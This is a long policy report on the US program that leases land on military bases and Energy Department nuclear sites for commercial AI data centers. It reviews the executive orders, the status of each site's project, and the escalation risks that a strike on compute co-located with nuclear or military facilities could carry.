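# AI data centers on US military bases and Energy Department nuclear sites

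## The 2025 federal land program and the ideas needed to judge it

Since 2025 the United States government has offered land on military bases and at Energy Department nuclear sites to private companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). The companies would lease the land, pay for and own the buildings, and find their own customers. The Energy Department has run supercomputers at its laboratories for decades, but commercial AI data centers are a new use of land inside or beside sites used to make parts of nuclear weapons, test bombers or watch for incoming missiles.

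The Savannah River Site in South Carolina is one such place. The government built it in the 1950s to produce plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, for nuclear weapons, and workers there still process tritium for today's warheads. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warhead stockpile, chose the contractor Amentum for talks on a data center lease at the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The Air Force offered land at five bases in October 2025, including Edwards Air Force Base in California, home to a test squadron that flies the B-2 bomber, as Defense One reported in *Air Force wants to put private AI data centers on its bases* (2025). In April 2026, it offered land at three Alaskan bases, including Clear Space Force Station, whose radars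 watch for missiles heading toward North America, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*.

### Why power and permits became the bottleneck

An AI data center is a building or campus full of servers that train or run AI models. Training is a very long calculation that sets a model's numerical parameters, called weights. Running a model means using it to answer users' requests. People in the field call the chips that do this work "compute", and here the word also covers the buildings and power the chips need.

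Developers describe the size of these projects in units of electricity, because the power supply limits how many chips can run. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a typical nuclear reactor (Mueller, 2021, *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?*). According to the Utah Office of Energy Development's *3 Types of Nuclear Reactors*, 300 megawatts can power 268,800 homes, so a gigawatt could power about 900,000. The Savannah River plan is for a one-gigawatt data center with two gigawatts of on-site generation, from natural gas at first and advanced reactors later.

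A new customer of that size needs power plants, substations and high-voltage lines that mostly do not exist yet. *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, estimated the cost of powering a one-gigawatt data center at 31 candidate sites, most of them on land that the military or the Energy Department controls. It found that nearly every site lacked the generating capacity and that the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data center itself. The federal government has plenty of empty land, but power is scarce, so an offer of land helps a developer only to the extent that it also brings power sooner.

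Power plants, pipelines and transmission lines need permits too. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their major decisions before they act, and other laws add reviews for air, water and endangered species. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan, a July 2025 policy paper, that this system made digital infrastructure "almost impossible to build" (quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*). The administration was writing as an advocate, and companies were building plenty of data centers on private land at the time. But RAND's finding about power and the administration's complaint about permits describe much the same delay, since a developer who must build a power plant must also get it approved.

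### From Biden's order to four nuclear sites

The leasing idea predates the Trump administration. On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Biden told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to find, if possible, at least three sites each that they could lease for a "frontier" AI data center, meaning one able to train a model about as good as the best of its day. The departments were to open a competition by March 31 and name winners by June 30. The winners were to aim to start construction by January 1, 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027. The Secretary of the Interior, who manages most other federal land, was to look for places where companies could build clean power plants to serve the data centers.

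As far as the law allowed, Biden's leases were to require tenants to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour and to pay every cost, including market rent. Tenants would have to follow government standards for protecting model weights from theft, disclose their investors, and let the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, help assess the dangers of models developed on the site. They would also have to offer those models to the government for national security work on terms no worse than the market's. The secretaries were to favor sites where a data center would not compromise "a competing national security concern".

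Under President Donald Trump, the Energy Department took the next step on April 3, 2025, when it published a request for information naming 16 of its sites, according to the department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). The department published each site's location and acreage and asked developers, energy companies and the public how they would build there and on what business terms, but the request transferred no land. The department argued that the sites already had energy infrastructure, that it could speed up permits for new generation such as nuclear plants, and that tenants could work with the laboratories next door. The request also listed "secure locations" as an advantage, according to Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025). The department kept the target of operation by the end of 2027.

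Trump then replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, 100 megawatts being roughly what 90,000 homes use. Most of the order concerns permits and money, and it also applies to private land. Trump directed the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements for qualifying projects. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, was to help create new "categorical exclusions", classes of project that skip detailed environmental review. The Environmental Protection Agency was to speed up its own permits and find polluted industrial land for reuse.

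Under the order, the Departments of the Interior and Energy were to offer authorizations for sites that their secretaries identified. The Secretary of Defense was to identify suitable sites on military installations and lease land competitively, when he judged it necessary or desirable and "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection is the military's term for guarding its people and facilities against attack. The order has no matching phrase for Energy Department land.

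On July 24 the Department of Energy cut its list of 16 sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky, and Savannah River. MeriTalk reported that the department would invite private partners to propose data centers and power plants at each site, and that it said it could choose the partners by the end of the year. Idaho is a center of reactor research, and Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant. Oak Ridge and Savannah River are nuclear weapons production sites, where workers make or process materials and parts for warheads. Nobody launches or commands nuclear weapons from any of the four, which matters a good deal for what an attack on them would mean.

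The program lost most of its conditions between January and July. Trump's order has no equivalent of Biden's rules on protecting model weights, testing models, disclosing investors or giving the government access. Agencies can still set such terms in individual solicitations, and some have set a few, so the terms now vary by agency. The Army's latest offer, for example, is open only to majority American-owned companies.

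The results also differ between sites. By August 2026 the Energy Department was not accepting the Oak Ridge proposals it had asked for, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, but it was going ahead with the Paducah plan that ABC News described in *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The military has continued to offer land, most recently on nine Army bases, which Cook (2026) lists in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*.

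### What a lease ties together

The military usually makes base land available through an enhanced use lease, a long lease to a private developer who pays rent in cash or in kind, meaning in services such as electricity or computing capacity. Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code authorizes these leases. The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains that the military is "the landlord, not the customer" under this law. Leases normally run for five years, though a service secretary can approve longer ones.

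The Air Force's offer of October 2025 is a clear example. The service's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that private owners will finance, build and run the data centers, mainly for commercial customers, and that the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any military use of them. Where feasible, the Air Force will move the base fence so that data center staff don't have to pass through the main gate. An airman might then reasonably regard the building as a private business next door, though a foreign military planner might not see it that way.

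Co-location means putting a data center on or beside a military or nuclear site. The worry is that this can create entanglement, where an attack on one asset also hits, or seems to threaten, another.

Entanglement by location occurs when a data center is near nuclear weapons facilities. Savannah River, for example, covers 310 square miles, so if a rival fired an accurate missile at a data center there, it might wreck the data center and leave the tritium buildings untouched. But American officers tracking the missile would see it flying toward a nuclear weapons site, and they might not know which building it was meant for until it landed.

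Entanglement by function comes from shared work or shared supply, and distance does little to reduce it. The Army's offer of November 2026, for example, requires the developer to be able to send power to the base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it flowing for at least 14 days. An enemy who disabled the developer's power plant to stop the AI work, whether with explosives or a cyberattack, would also cut off the base's backup electricity, even if the plant were miles from the nearest barracks.

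### How a small attack could grow, or fail to happen

The attack discussed in this report is a limited strike, meaning a physical or cyber attack intended only to disable AI compute. A government might consider one if it feared a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

Such a strike could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a war grows because one side's limited action looks to the other like a larger threat. This can happen even if no one misfires or loses control of a weapon. If an attacker used a conventional missile to destroy the chips in a data center at Clear, officers in Washington would see an attack on a station that warns of nuclear missiles. They would expect to see the same thing if the attacker were trying to blind them before a nuclear launch. They might then raise the alert level of their own nuclear forces, and if the attacker noticed, each side would have reason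 to fear waiting.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack, either by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial). Under deterrence by punishment, a government might threaten to destroy one of the attacker's data centers if it loses one of its own. Deterrence by denial would include air defenses around a data center and spare capacity elsewhere, since an attacker gains little by destroying chips whose work can move to another state overnight. Denial depends on what the defender has built, whereas punishment works only if the attacker believes the defender would carry out the threat, and a threat to risk nuclear war over a commercial building is hard to believe.

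A traditional answer to that problem of belief is a tripwire, an asset placed so that an attack on it would draw its owner into a wider fight. The small American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have held the city against the Soviet army. Its value was that the Soviets could not take the city without killing American soldiers, and no president could easily have stayed out of the war after that. By the same reasoning, a data center beside a weapons plant might be safer than one in an ordinary business park, because an attacker could not strike it without seeming to strike the plant.

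In both a tripwire and inadvertent escalation, a small attack sets off a large response. The difference is whether the attacker understands this link beforehand and holds back, or discovers it afterwards. A tripwire that a rival has not noticed, or does not believe in, deters nobody and still carries the risk of escalation. The Soviets, by contrast, knew about the Berlin garrison. Trump's July order and the Energy Department's announcements justify the land program by speed, power and American leadership in AI, and do not mention using data centers to deter an attack.

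### Three positions and five questions

Supporters of the program argue that federal land is the fastest place to build the compute the country needs. Critics respond that a strike on data centers built there would also hit the surrounding military or nuclear site, which could turn an attack on chips into a nuclear crisis. Others accept that description but argue that a rival who knows how much a strike would hit is less likely to attempt one.

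Five disputed questions divide them. The first is whether a base protects a data center from attack, since fences and guards may stop a saboteur but do nothing about a missile. The second is whether compute adds any risk at a site that is already a nuclear target, as Savannah River may have been long before anyone proposed a data center there. If the added risk is close to zero, the critics' case is much weaker, and so is the case of those who hope for a tripwire.

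Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "the next Manhattan project", after the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Would foreign governments see commercial tenants on nuclear land as part of a state program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work? The answer may depend partly on who would control the compute in a war, since a landlord whose soldiers guard the site has options that an ordinary landlord lacks. If governments one day agreed to limit AI and check each other's data centers, could international inspectors enter sites where neighboring buildings hold nuclear weapons secrets?

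## Data centers at Energy Department nuclear sites

A strike on a data center could also damage nearby facilities, which differ widely among the Energy Department's sites. Savannah River and Oak Ridge are active weapons production sites, and Idaho National Laboratory is a working research center. At Paducah and at a fifth site near Portsmouth, Ohio, which joined the program after the first four, crews are cleaning up uranium plants that closed years ago.

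The projects have also reached different stages, which are easy to confuse because officials announce them all in similar ways. The department first asks for proposals, then chooses a company to negotiate with. A later lease gives the company land but no customers, power or permits. By early December 2026, the Portsmouth developer had signed a customer and ground clearing had begun. The department had chosen developers for Paducah and Savannah River, rejected the companies that wanted to build at Oak Ridge, and did not appear to have picked anyone for Idaho.

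### Savannah River

Workers at the Savannah River Site still prepare refills of tritium for the US nuclear warheads that use it to boost their explosive force. The warheads need regular refills because about half of any supply of tritium decays every 12 years, and the arsenal would slowly weaken if the work stopped for long enough. A July 2026 WTOP report on the program described the site as a complex where the government "once produced" tritium and plutonium for weapons, and the reactors that made them have shut down.

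The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the site, also plans a plant there to make plutonium pits, the cores that start a warhead's nuclear explosion. The weapons work at Savannah River is therefore likely to grow during the life of any data center lease. The site's management may change too. Bennet reported in *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* (2026) that NNSA has extended the current operator's contract for a final year, at a cost of up to $2.3 billion, while it reviews bids to run the site long term. The winning bidder would take over a site with a private construction project inside its boundary.

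NNSA asked for data center proposals in September 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. On July 20, 2026, it chose Amentum to negotiate a "phased lease", which presumably means Amentum would take the land in stages. NNSA (2026) said the project would also make more power available to the grid, which helps explain why the planned gas and nuclear plants would be twice the size of the data center. It did not say whether the tritium buildings would also draw on that power, which would make the weapons work depend on the developer's power plants too.

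Amentum leads a group of companies that includes DC BLOX, which describes itself as the group's digital infrastructure partner and has 23 data centers open or in development across six southeastern states. When they announced the project, neither NNSA nor DC BLOX named a company that would use the computers. NNSA also stressed that it had not awarded a lease. Amentum must first complete the negotiations, permitting, and safety and security evaluations, and obtain other federal approvals.

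The announcement did not give the data center's location on the site, which is the most important fact for judging the danger. Savannah River is nearly 20 miles across, so the data center could be a few hundred yards from the tritium buildings or more than ten miles away. At a few hundred yards, a missile that missed the data center could hit the weapons plant, but at more than ten miles the plant would be safe from the blast.

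The lease talks seem to have produced no public result by December. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, still described the site as a future home for data centers. He counted 12 data center projects in the Savannah River basin, which together would need an estimated 6,325 megawatts. Google is planning one outside Augusta, Meta has one in Aiken County, South Carolina, and OpenAI plans another near the city of Savannah. Amentum's gigawatt would be a modest part of a boom that is mostly on private land. It would also be the part next to a nuclear weapons plant, and the private projects suggest that developers in the region could build elsewhere.

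### Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee has several sites with very different uses. The Y-12 plant makes uranium parts for warheads and stores highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. Oak Ridge National Laboratory does scientific research and has some of the government's fastest supercomputers. The East Tennessee Technology Park is the former site of K-25, a vast plant, now demolished, that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

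On October 27, 2025, the Energy Department asked for proposals to build data centers on two parcels, both several miles from the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant. The smaller parcel covers 95 acres at a road junction just west of the national laboratory. The larger covers 150 acres at the technology park, which on a map is eight or nine miles from Y-12 in a straight line. Pounds reported that 83 of the 150 acres belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. A data center on either parcel would legally have been on a nuclear weapons production site, but a blast there would have been unlikely to damage Y-12.

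Companies sent in proposals before the December 1, 2025, deadline. In August 2026 Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department's cleanup office at Oak Ridge, told Pounds that the department was turning them down for now so it could finish and sign leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He said the department had not decided what work Oak Ridge would do in the future or whether that work would include large data centers.

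Williams gave no reason for this beyond the department's focus on the other sites, and he said that Oak Ridge, like them, had the land, water and transmission lines for AI projects. He did not suggest that the department was having second thoughts about putting commercial targets near Y-12. Local politics may have played some part. Anderson and Roane counties, which contain Oak Ridge, have adopted two-year bans on new data centers, though the bans don't apply inside the city, which has its own zoning rules.

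The department's organization may also help explain the shift away from Oak Ridge. Its Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old nuclear sites and makes the land usable again, has led the work at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth. That office might reasonably prefer Paducah and Portsmouth, the sites of two closed plants that need new employers. NNSA has run the Savannah River competition separately, and the department pressed ahead there in the same summer that it paused at Oak Ridge. Because both are weapons sites, the shift is weak evidence of the department's view of data centers near weapons work.

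### Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory's desert site covers 890 square miles, almost three times the area of Savannah River, so it has more room than any of the other sites to keep a data center away from sensitive buildings. Although the site makes no warheads, the Navy's reactor program examines used fuel there from its nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. An attack on that work would not hit a bomb or a missile, but it would hit a facility that supports ships carrying nuclear weapons.

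When the Department of Energy chose its first four sites, the laboratory's director, John Wagner, argued that AI needs nuclear power and could in turn speed up reactor construction. Clayco (2026), a construction company, said in February that it had joined a consortium that had proposed a nuclear-powered data center at the laboratory, subject to the department's approval. Deep Atomic, a Swiss American company that designs small reactors, leads the consortium.

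The department does not seem to have announced a winner since then, and it has not explained the delay in Idaho. The choice of reactor may be unrelated, but a developer whose plan depends on a new kind of reactor would probably need longer to start than one who can burn gas for the first few years, as Amentum intends to do in South Carolina.

Idaho also competed in a separate Energy Department search for states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", where companies would make, enrich, recycle and dispose of reactor fuel. The campuses could also include data centers, depending on the host, according to Local News 8's *Idaho among finalists for DOE's Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus project* (2026). Idaho was one of five finalists in July, but on December 2, Erblat and Merzbach (2026) reported in *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* that the department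 was moving forward with three other states.

Idaho is still negotiating with the department, as Mullenix reported in *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus* (2026). The decision did not settle who, if anyone, will build a data center at the laboratory under the 2025 land program. It could matter for Tennessee, where a nuclear campus might give the department a new reason to consider data centers. However, a Tennessee campus would not have to be at Oak Ridge or include a data center.

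### Paducah

For decades the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Portsmouth plant in Ohio enriched uranium, first for nuclear weapons and later mostly for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily. Both plants used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that each let through slightly more of the lighter uranium-235. The pumps used enormous amounts of electricity, so utilities built heavy transmission lines to both sites. Now that the pumps have stopped, those lines are one of the sites' main advantages for data centers.

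The Paducah enrichment plant shut down in 2013. The site covers about 3,550 acres (5.5 square miles), so a data center anywhere on it would be within about three miles of the old enrichment buildings. ABC News reported that the department estimates cleanup will cost about $17 billion and continue until 2065, partly because contamination has spread into the groundwater. Paducah also stores decades' worth of uranium waste, and the department is working on plans to give some of it to two companies that hope to enrich it again for power plants. A stray missile could create a serious local hazard there, but it would not reduce the number of warheads the United States could build or use, because the enrichment buildings no longer support the arsenal.

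The department asked for offers in November 2025 and announced its choices on July 29, 2026. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate the data center campus. NextEra Energy, a power company, will build and own the energy supply. The campus would use 1.8 gigawatts, and NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries at or near the campus, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department put the private investment at more than $100 billion and said construction should finish in 2031.

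That sum is uncertain. A Brookfield spokesperson told the Associated Press that about 30% of it would pay for building the data center and power supply. The rest would go toward servers, chips and other equipment, which nobody is likely to buy until a customer agrees to use the space, and Brookfield was still looking for customers in July. Kentucky's utility regulators also had to approve the agreement to supply the power. Williams said the department was still working to complete and sign leases in late August, so its deal with Brookfield was apparently not yet final.

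Protect McCracken County, a new local group, wants an independent study of the project's effect on a river that supplies drinking water to five million people downstream. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, worries that the department will get around the normal permits and that ordinary customers will pay for the power plants. If regulators or courts agreed with either group, the project could take longer than the department expects.

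### Portsmouth

The Portsmouth plant, near Piketon, Ohio, joined the program late, but its project is the furthest along. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is developing it. The project's gas power plants are part of a trade deal between the United States and Japan.

Baxtel's *SB Energy*, a data center directory entry, dates the department's approval of a 189-acre lease to November 2025 and the lease itself to February 2026. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) broadly supports this, stating in March that SB Energy "is leasing federal land" and would begin on 189 acres. Williams's remark in August about finishing leases at Portsmouth is hard to reconcile with a deal fully settled in February. The department may have been negotiating over more land, or some terms may have remained open.

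On March 20, 2026, three cabinet secretaries came to Piketon for a groundbreaking ceremony. They promised a ten-gigawatt data center and 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation, the latter with $33.3 billion in Japanese funding, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). The first step would be an 800-megawatt data center costing $10 billion. An SB Energy official said the density of existing power lines had helped attract the company, according to WVXU's *Sen. Moreno* (2026). By then, crews had demolished some of the old enrichment buildings.

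#### A federal project that moved next door

Two months after the ceremony, SB Energy applied to Ohio for a permit to build a ten-gigawatt complex on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland north and east of the old plant. A spokesperson told a local reporter that ten gigawatts was the total for federal and private land together and that the company had not decided how to divide it. Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, also noted that cleanup of the federal site will probably continue into the next decade, and he could not establish how much of the land there was ready for building. The unfinished cleanup may be one reason the company looked elsewhere.

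SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a separate filing with the federal government, places the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land "adjacent to the existing DOE site". The coordinates in the filing are a mile or two east of the middle of the old plant. The company sought a place in FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large projects and publishes a timetable for them. It asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit for the private land, but not with any Energy Department permits.

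The Permitting Council accepted the project into the FAST-41 program in June, and its announcement, *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), describes a site on both federal and nearby private land. Salley's *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (2026) reports that by October, SB Energy was telling investors in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing that it expected to build a substantial majority of the campus off Energy Department property. Salley also examined state applications from September and October, which cover six large data center buildings near one country road, another computing site along a second road, and a 1.77-gigawatt gas plant.

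By a rough calculation, federal land could hold only about 6% of the campus's computing capacity. SB Energy has planned 17 buildings with a combined capacity of 8,024 megawatts, an average of about 470 megawatts each, and Baxtel's directory entry assigns the 189 acres of leased federal land to a single building. The estimate assumes that the entry is right and that the building is of average size. SB Energy could still lease more federal land, and it may also move the first building. In August, Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that it was unclear whether even the earliest data centers would stand on the federal site.

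#### What is signed, and what still has to be built

In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease about eight gigawatts of the campus for 20 years, with a separate lease for each of the 17 buildings. The chipmaker Nvidia will supply the computing systems and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The deal initially covered 4.25 gigawatts, with an option for another 3.75, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. Nvidia has also promised to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI goes bankrupt or stops paying. None of the other Energy Department projects has announced a customer.

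OpenAI said that the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the capacity it has leased, should be ready in 2028 and would run mainly on power from the existing grid. The rest will need new power plants and transmission lines, but the signed commitments are much weaker than the speeches in March suggested. *Route 23, Ohio*, a newsletter article that reviews SB Energy's filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), found that in November the company was still describing the gas plants as "not yet financed or constructed". A company partly owned by the US Commerce Department would own the plants, but SB Energy told investors that it had no agreement with any government body on paying for, building or running them. The filing is better evidence than the speeches because a company can be sued for misleading investors.

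Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations. The leases let OpenAI withdraw in some circumstances if SB Energy misses its deadlines. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms under which SB Energy would pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion over about 15 years if it builds all 17 buildings, in exchange for a property tax exemption. The county was still asking residents for comments and had not reached a final agreement.

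Of the five sites, Portsmouth would probably interest a rival most. Federal officials describe it as a data center for "frontier training", OpenAI is one of the leading AI developers, and the planned capacity is more than four times Paducah's. But there would be much less nuclear activity nearby than at Savannah River. The enrichment plant is closed, and the main active nuclear operation on the reservation is a small centrifuge plant where Centrus enriches uranium for reactor fuel. An attacker could do great damage to American AI there without damaging anything the nuclear arsenal depends on today.

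### Where the projects stand

The table groups the sites by their current nuclear work. Oak Ridge also has a national laboratory, but the table lists it with the weapons production sites because of Y-12.

| Site | Nuclear work today | Land for the data center | Developer and size | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Active weapons production sites** | | | | |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium for warheads; planned plutonium pit plant | Location not announced; the site is nearly 20 miles across | Amentum; 1 GW, with about 2 GW of generation | Lease talks since July 2026; no award announced |
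| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium parts for warheads at Y-12; national laboratory | 95 and 150 acres, both several miles from Y-12 | None | Department turned down proposals for now (August 2026) |
| **Working laboratory** | | | | |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor research; study of used naval fuel | Location not announced; the site covers 890 square miles | None announced; Deep Atomic's group has made a proposal | No sign of a decision by December 2026 |
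| **Closed enrichment plants** | | | | |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Cleanup; uranium waste storage | Part of the 3,550-acre site | Brookfield and NextEra; 1.8 GW | Developers chosen July 2026; lease still in progress in August |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Cleanup; small civilian enrichment plant | 189 federal acres; most of the campus on private land nearby | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant; about 8 GW leased of a planned 10 GW | Land cleared by November 2026; no foundations |

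The projects furthest along are at the two closed plants, where a strike would hit a cleanup site and perhaps some stored uranium. This weakens the critics' broadest claim, that the Energy Department is surrounding its weapons plants with AI data centers. So far only Savannah River has both active warhead work and a chosen developer, although the department could return to Oak Ridge.

The department originally aimed to have data centers running by the end of 2027, but the earliest opening date any of these developers has given is 2028, for a first phase at Portsmouth that may not be on federal land.

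The government has not awarded the lease at Savannah River, so it still has time to reduce the danger there. NNSA could put the data center near the edge of the site and keep its power supply separate from that of the tritium plant. Those choices would protect the weapons work from a stray missile or a power failure, but they would do less to keep officers from misreading a missile in flight.

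## Data centers leased on Air Force and Army bases

The Air Force and the Army have offered land for data centers at 19 bases since October 2025, several times as many sites as the Energy Department, but they have made less progress. By early December 2026 the Army had chosen developers to negotiate with at two bases, and the Air Force did not appear to have chosen any. Neither service seems to have signed a lease.

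The military's terms would tie a base to its tenant more closely than anything the Energy Department has announced. The Army wants computing capacity as rent at the two bases where it has chosen developers. The Army and the Air Force also want to use power from a developer's plant when the public grid fails.

### The Air Force's first five bases

The Air Force opened its lease competition on October 15, 2025, offering 3,101 acres at five bases. This was the Defense Department's first concrete step under Trump's July order, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers*. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) limited the competition to projects that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power and cost at least $500 million. Leases could run for up to 50 years, and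 developers would pay for all their own utilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*.

Bidders also had to show that they had completed at least three AI data centers in the past three years, each drawing more than 100 megawatts of new power. Few companies could have met that requirement in 2025. The requirement kept out speculators who might have tied up the land for years, but it left the Air Force dependent on a few developers with plenty of other places to build.

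Defense One reported the acreage at each base, which the table sets beside the base's main work.

| Base | Main work | Acres offered |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards, California | Flight testing, including the B-21 bomber | 2,115 |
| Davis-Monthan, Arizona | Rescue units; storage of retired aircraft | 300 |
| Arnold, Tennessee | Wind tunnels and engine tests | 274 |
| Robins, Georgia | Aircraft repair and overhaul | 219 |
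| McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, New Jersey | Air transport and refueling; Army training | 193 |

None of these bases operates nuclear missiles or keeps bombers ready for nuclear missions. Edwards comes closest to having a nuclear role. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* calls it the service's premier flight test center and the home of the B-21 program, and the Air Force is building the B-21 to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. A strike that damaged the test aircraft could delay the bomber, but it would not weaken the existing nuclear force.

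The land at Edwards lies along the inside edge of the base, near existing transmission lines and away from populated areas, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. The base covers hundreds of square miles, so a data center there could be far from the runways. Davis-Monthan, in Tucson, has much less room. In its *Commercial Data Center RFI*, the Air Force first asked companies about leasing up to 620 acres south of the flight line for a data center of 500 megawatts or more. The request cites only Trump's orders of January 2025, so it probably came before the October offer. The Air Force ended up offering about half as much land on the western edge of the base, next to an industrial area with a power plant, according to the local television station KGUN 9.

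#### Inside or outside the fence

Edwards advertised its parcels as having the "security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property". But the Air Force still hopes to move the base fence, and the data center's workers will have to meet the base's entry requirements only if it can't.

Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a research group, told Defense One that letting many outsiders onto a base creates room for espionage and sabotage. At Edwards, for example, a spy with a job at the data center might watch secret aircraft come and go. Moving the fence so that the data center sits outside it would keep the workers farther from the base's secrets, but the data center would lose the barrier that is supposed to make a base safer than an ordinary industrial park. An Air Force spokesperson said the service would take proper precautions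 to protect the base and its assets.

#### No bids at Arnold

The Air Force expected to choose its developers in January 2026, but the competition evidently ran late, because companies still had until May 29 to submit proposals for Arnold. Miller reported in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* that the companies taking part had told the Air Force they would not submit any.

Miller gave no reason for their decision. The Air Force had said it picked the five bases for "market analysis, infrastructure availability, and strategic importance", so it apparently misjudged the market at Arnold, at least on the terms it offered. It does not seem to have announced a winner at any of the other four bases either. This is weak evidence that developers are eager to build on military land, though the Air Force may still be negotiating in private.

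### A larger offer in Alaska

In April 2026, while it was still waiting for proposals in the other states, the Air Force offered about 4,700 acres at three Alaskan bases, 50 percent more than in its first round. In *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*, Jamison (2026) reported that the land was in 12 parcels and that the Air Force would give companies tours of all three bases at the end of the month.

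Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, in Anchorage, and Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks, both host fighter squadrons. An attack on either would be a serious attack on American air power in the Pacific and the Arctic, but neither base has a nuclear mission comparable to that of the third site, Clear Space Force Station.

Damage to a test hangar at Edwards might set the Air Force back a few months, whereas damage to Clear's radars could immediately leave a gap in its missile-warning coverage. A data center's location therefore matters more at Clear than at any other base the Air Force or Army has offered. The Air Force could remove this danger at little loss by dropping Clear from the offer and keeping the parcels at the two fighter bases.

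Power may be a bigger obstacle for the companies. Alaska's main electric grid is not connected to the grids of Canada or the rest of the United States, so a developer could not import hundreds of megawatts and would probably have to build a power plant. The Air Force does not appear to have chosen a developer for any of the three bases.

### Fort Bliss and Dugway

The Army started later than the Air Force but moved faster. In January 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) invited proposals for commercial data centers at Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, with responses due by February 23. According to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, companies had to plan for at least 100 megawatts of "behind-the-meter" power, which reaches the data center without passing through the public grid. They would need enough power for the complete data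 center within five years of signing a lease.

On March 26, about a month after the deadline, the U.S. Army announced that it had "conditionally selected" two companies. Carlyle, an investment firm, would develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data center builder owned by investment funds of KKR and BlackRock, would develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway. Each company gained the exclusive right to negotiate with the Army, which stressed that the deals were not final.

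The Army did not announce a developer for Fort Hood or Fort Bragg, and it offered land at both bases again in November, which suggests that it had not found an acceptable proposal for either. Nearby housing may have made the sites difficult to develop. Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* reported that one area at Fort Hood was within half a mile of homes and businesses, and several possible sites at Fort Bragg were as close to civilian housing. The Army had asked bidders to assess local opposition, so it knew that residents might object.

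#### A very large project in El Paso

Fort Bliss is home to the Army's 1st Armored Division and to air and missile defense units. Its data center would use three gigawatts, according to the local outlet El Paso Matters, cited in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*. That is more electricity than all 460,000 El Paso Electric customers use together. If that figure is right, the project would be larger than those at Paducah and Savannah River combined, and second only to Portsmouth among the federal projects.

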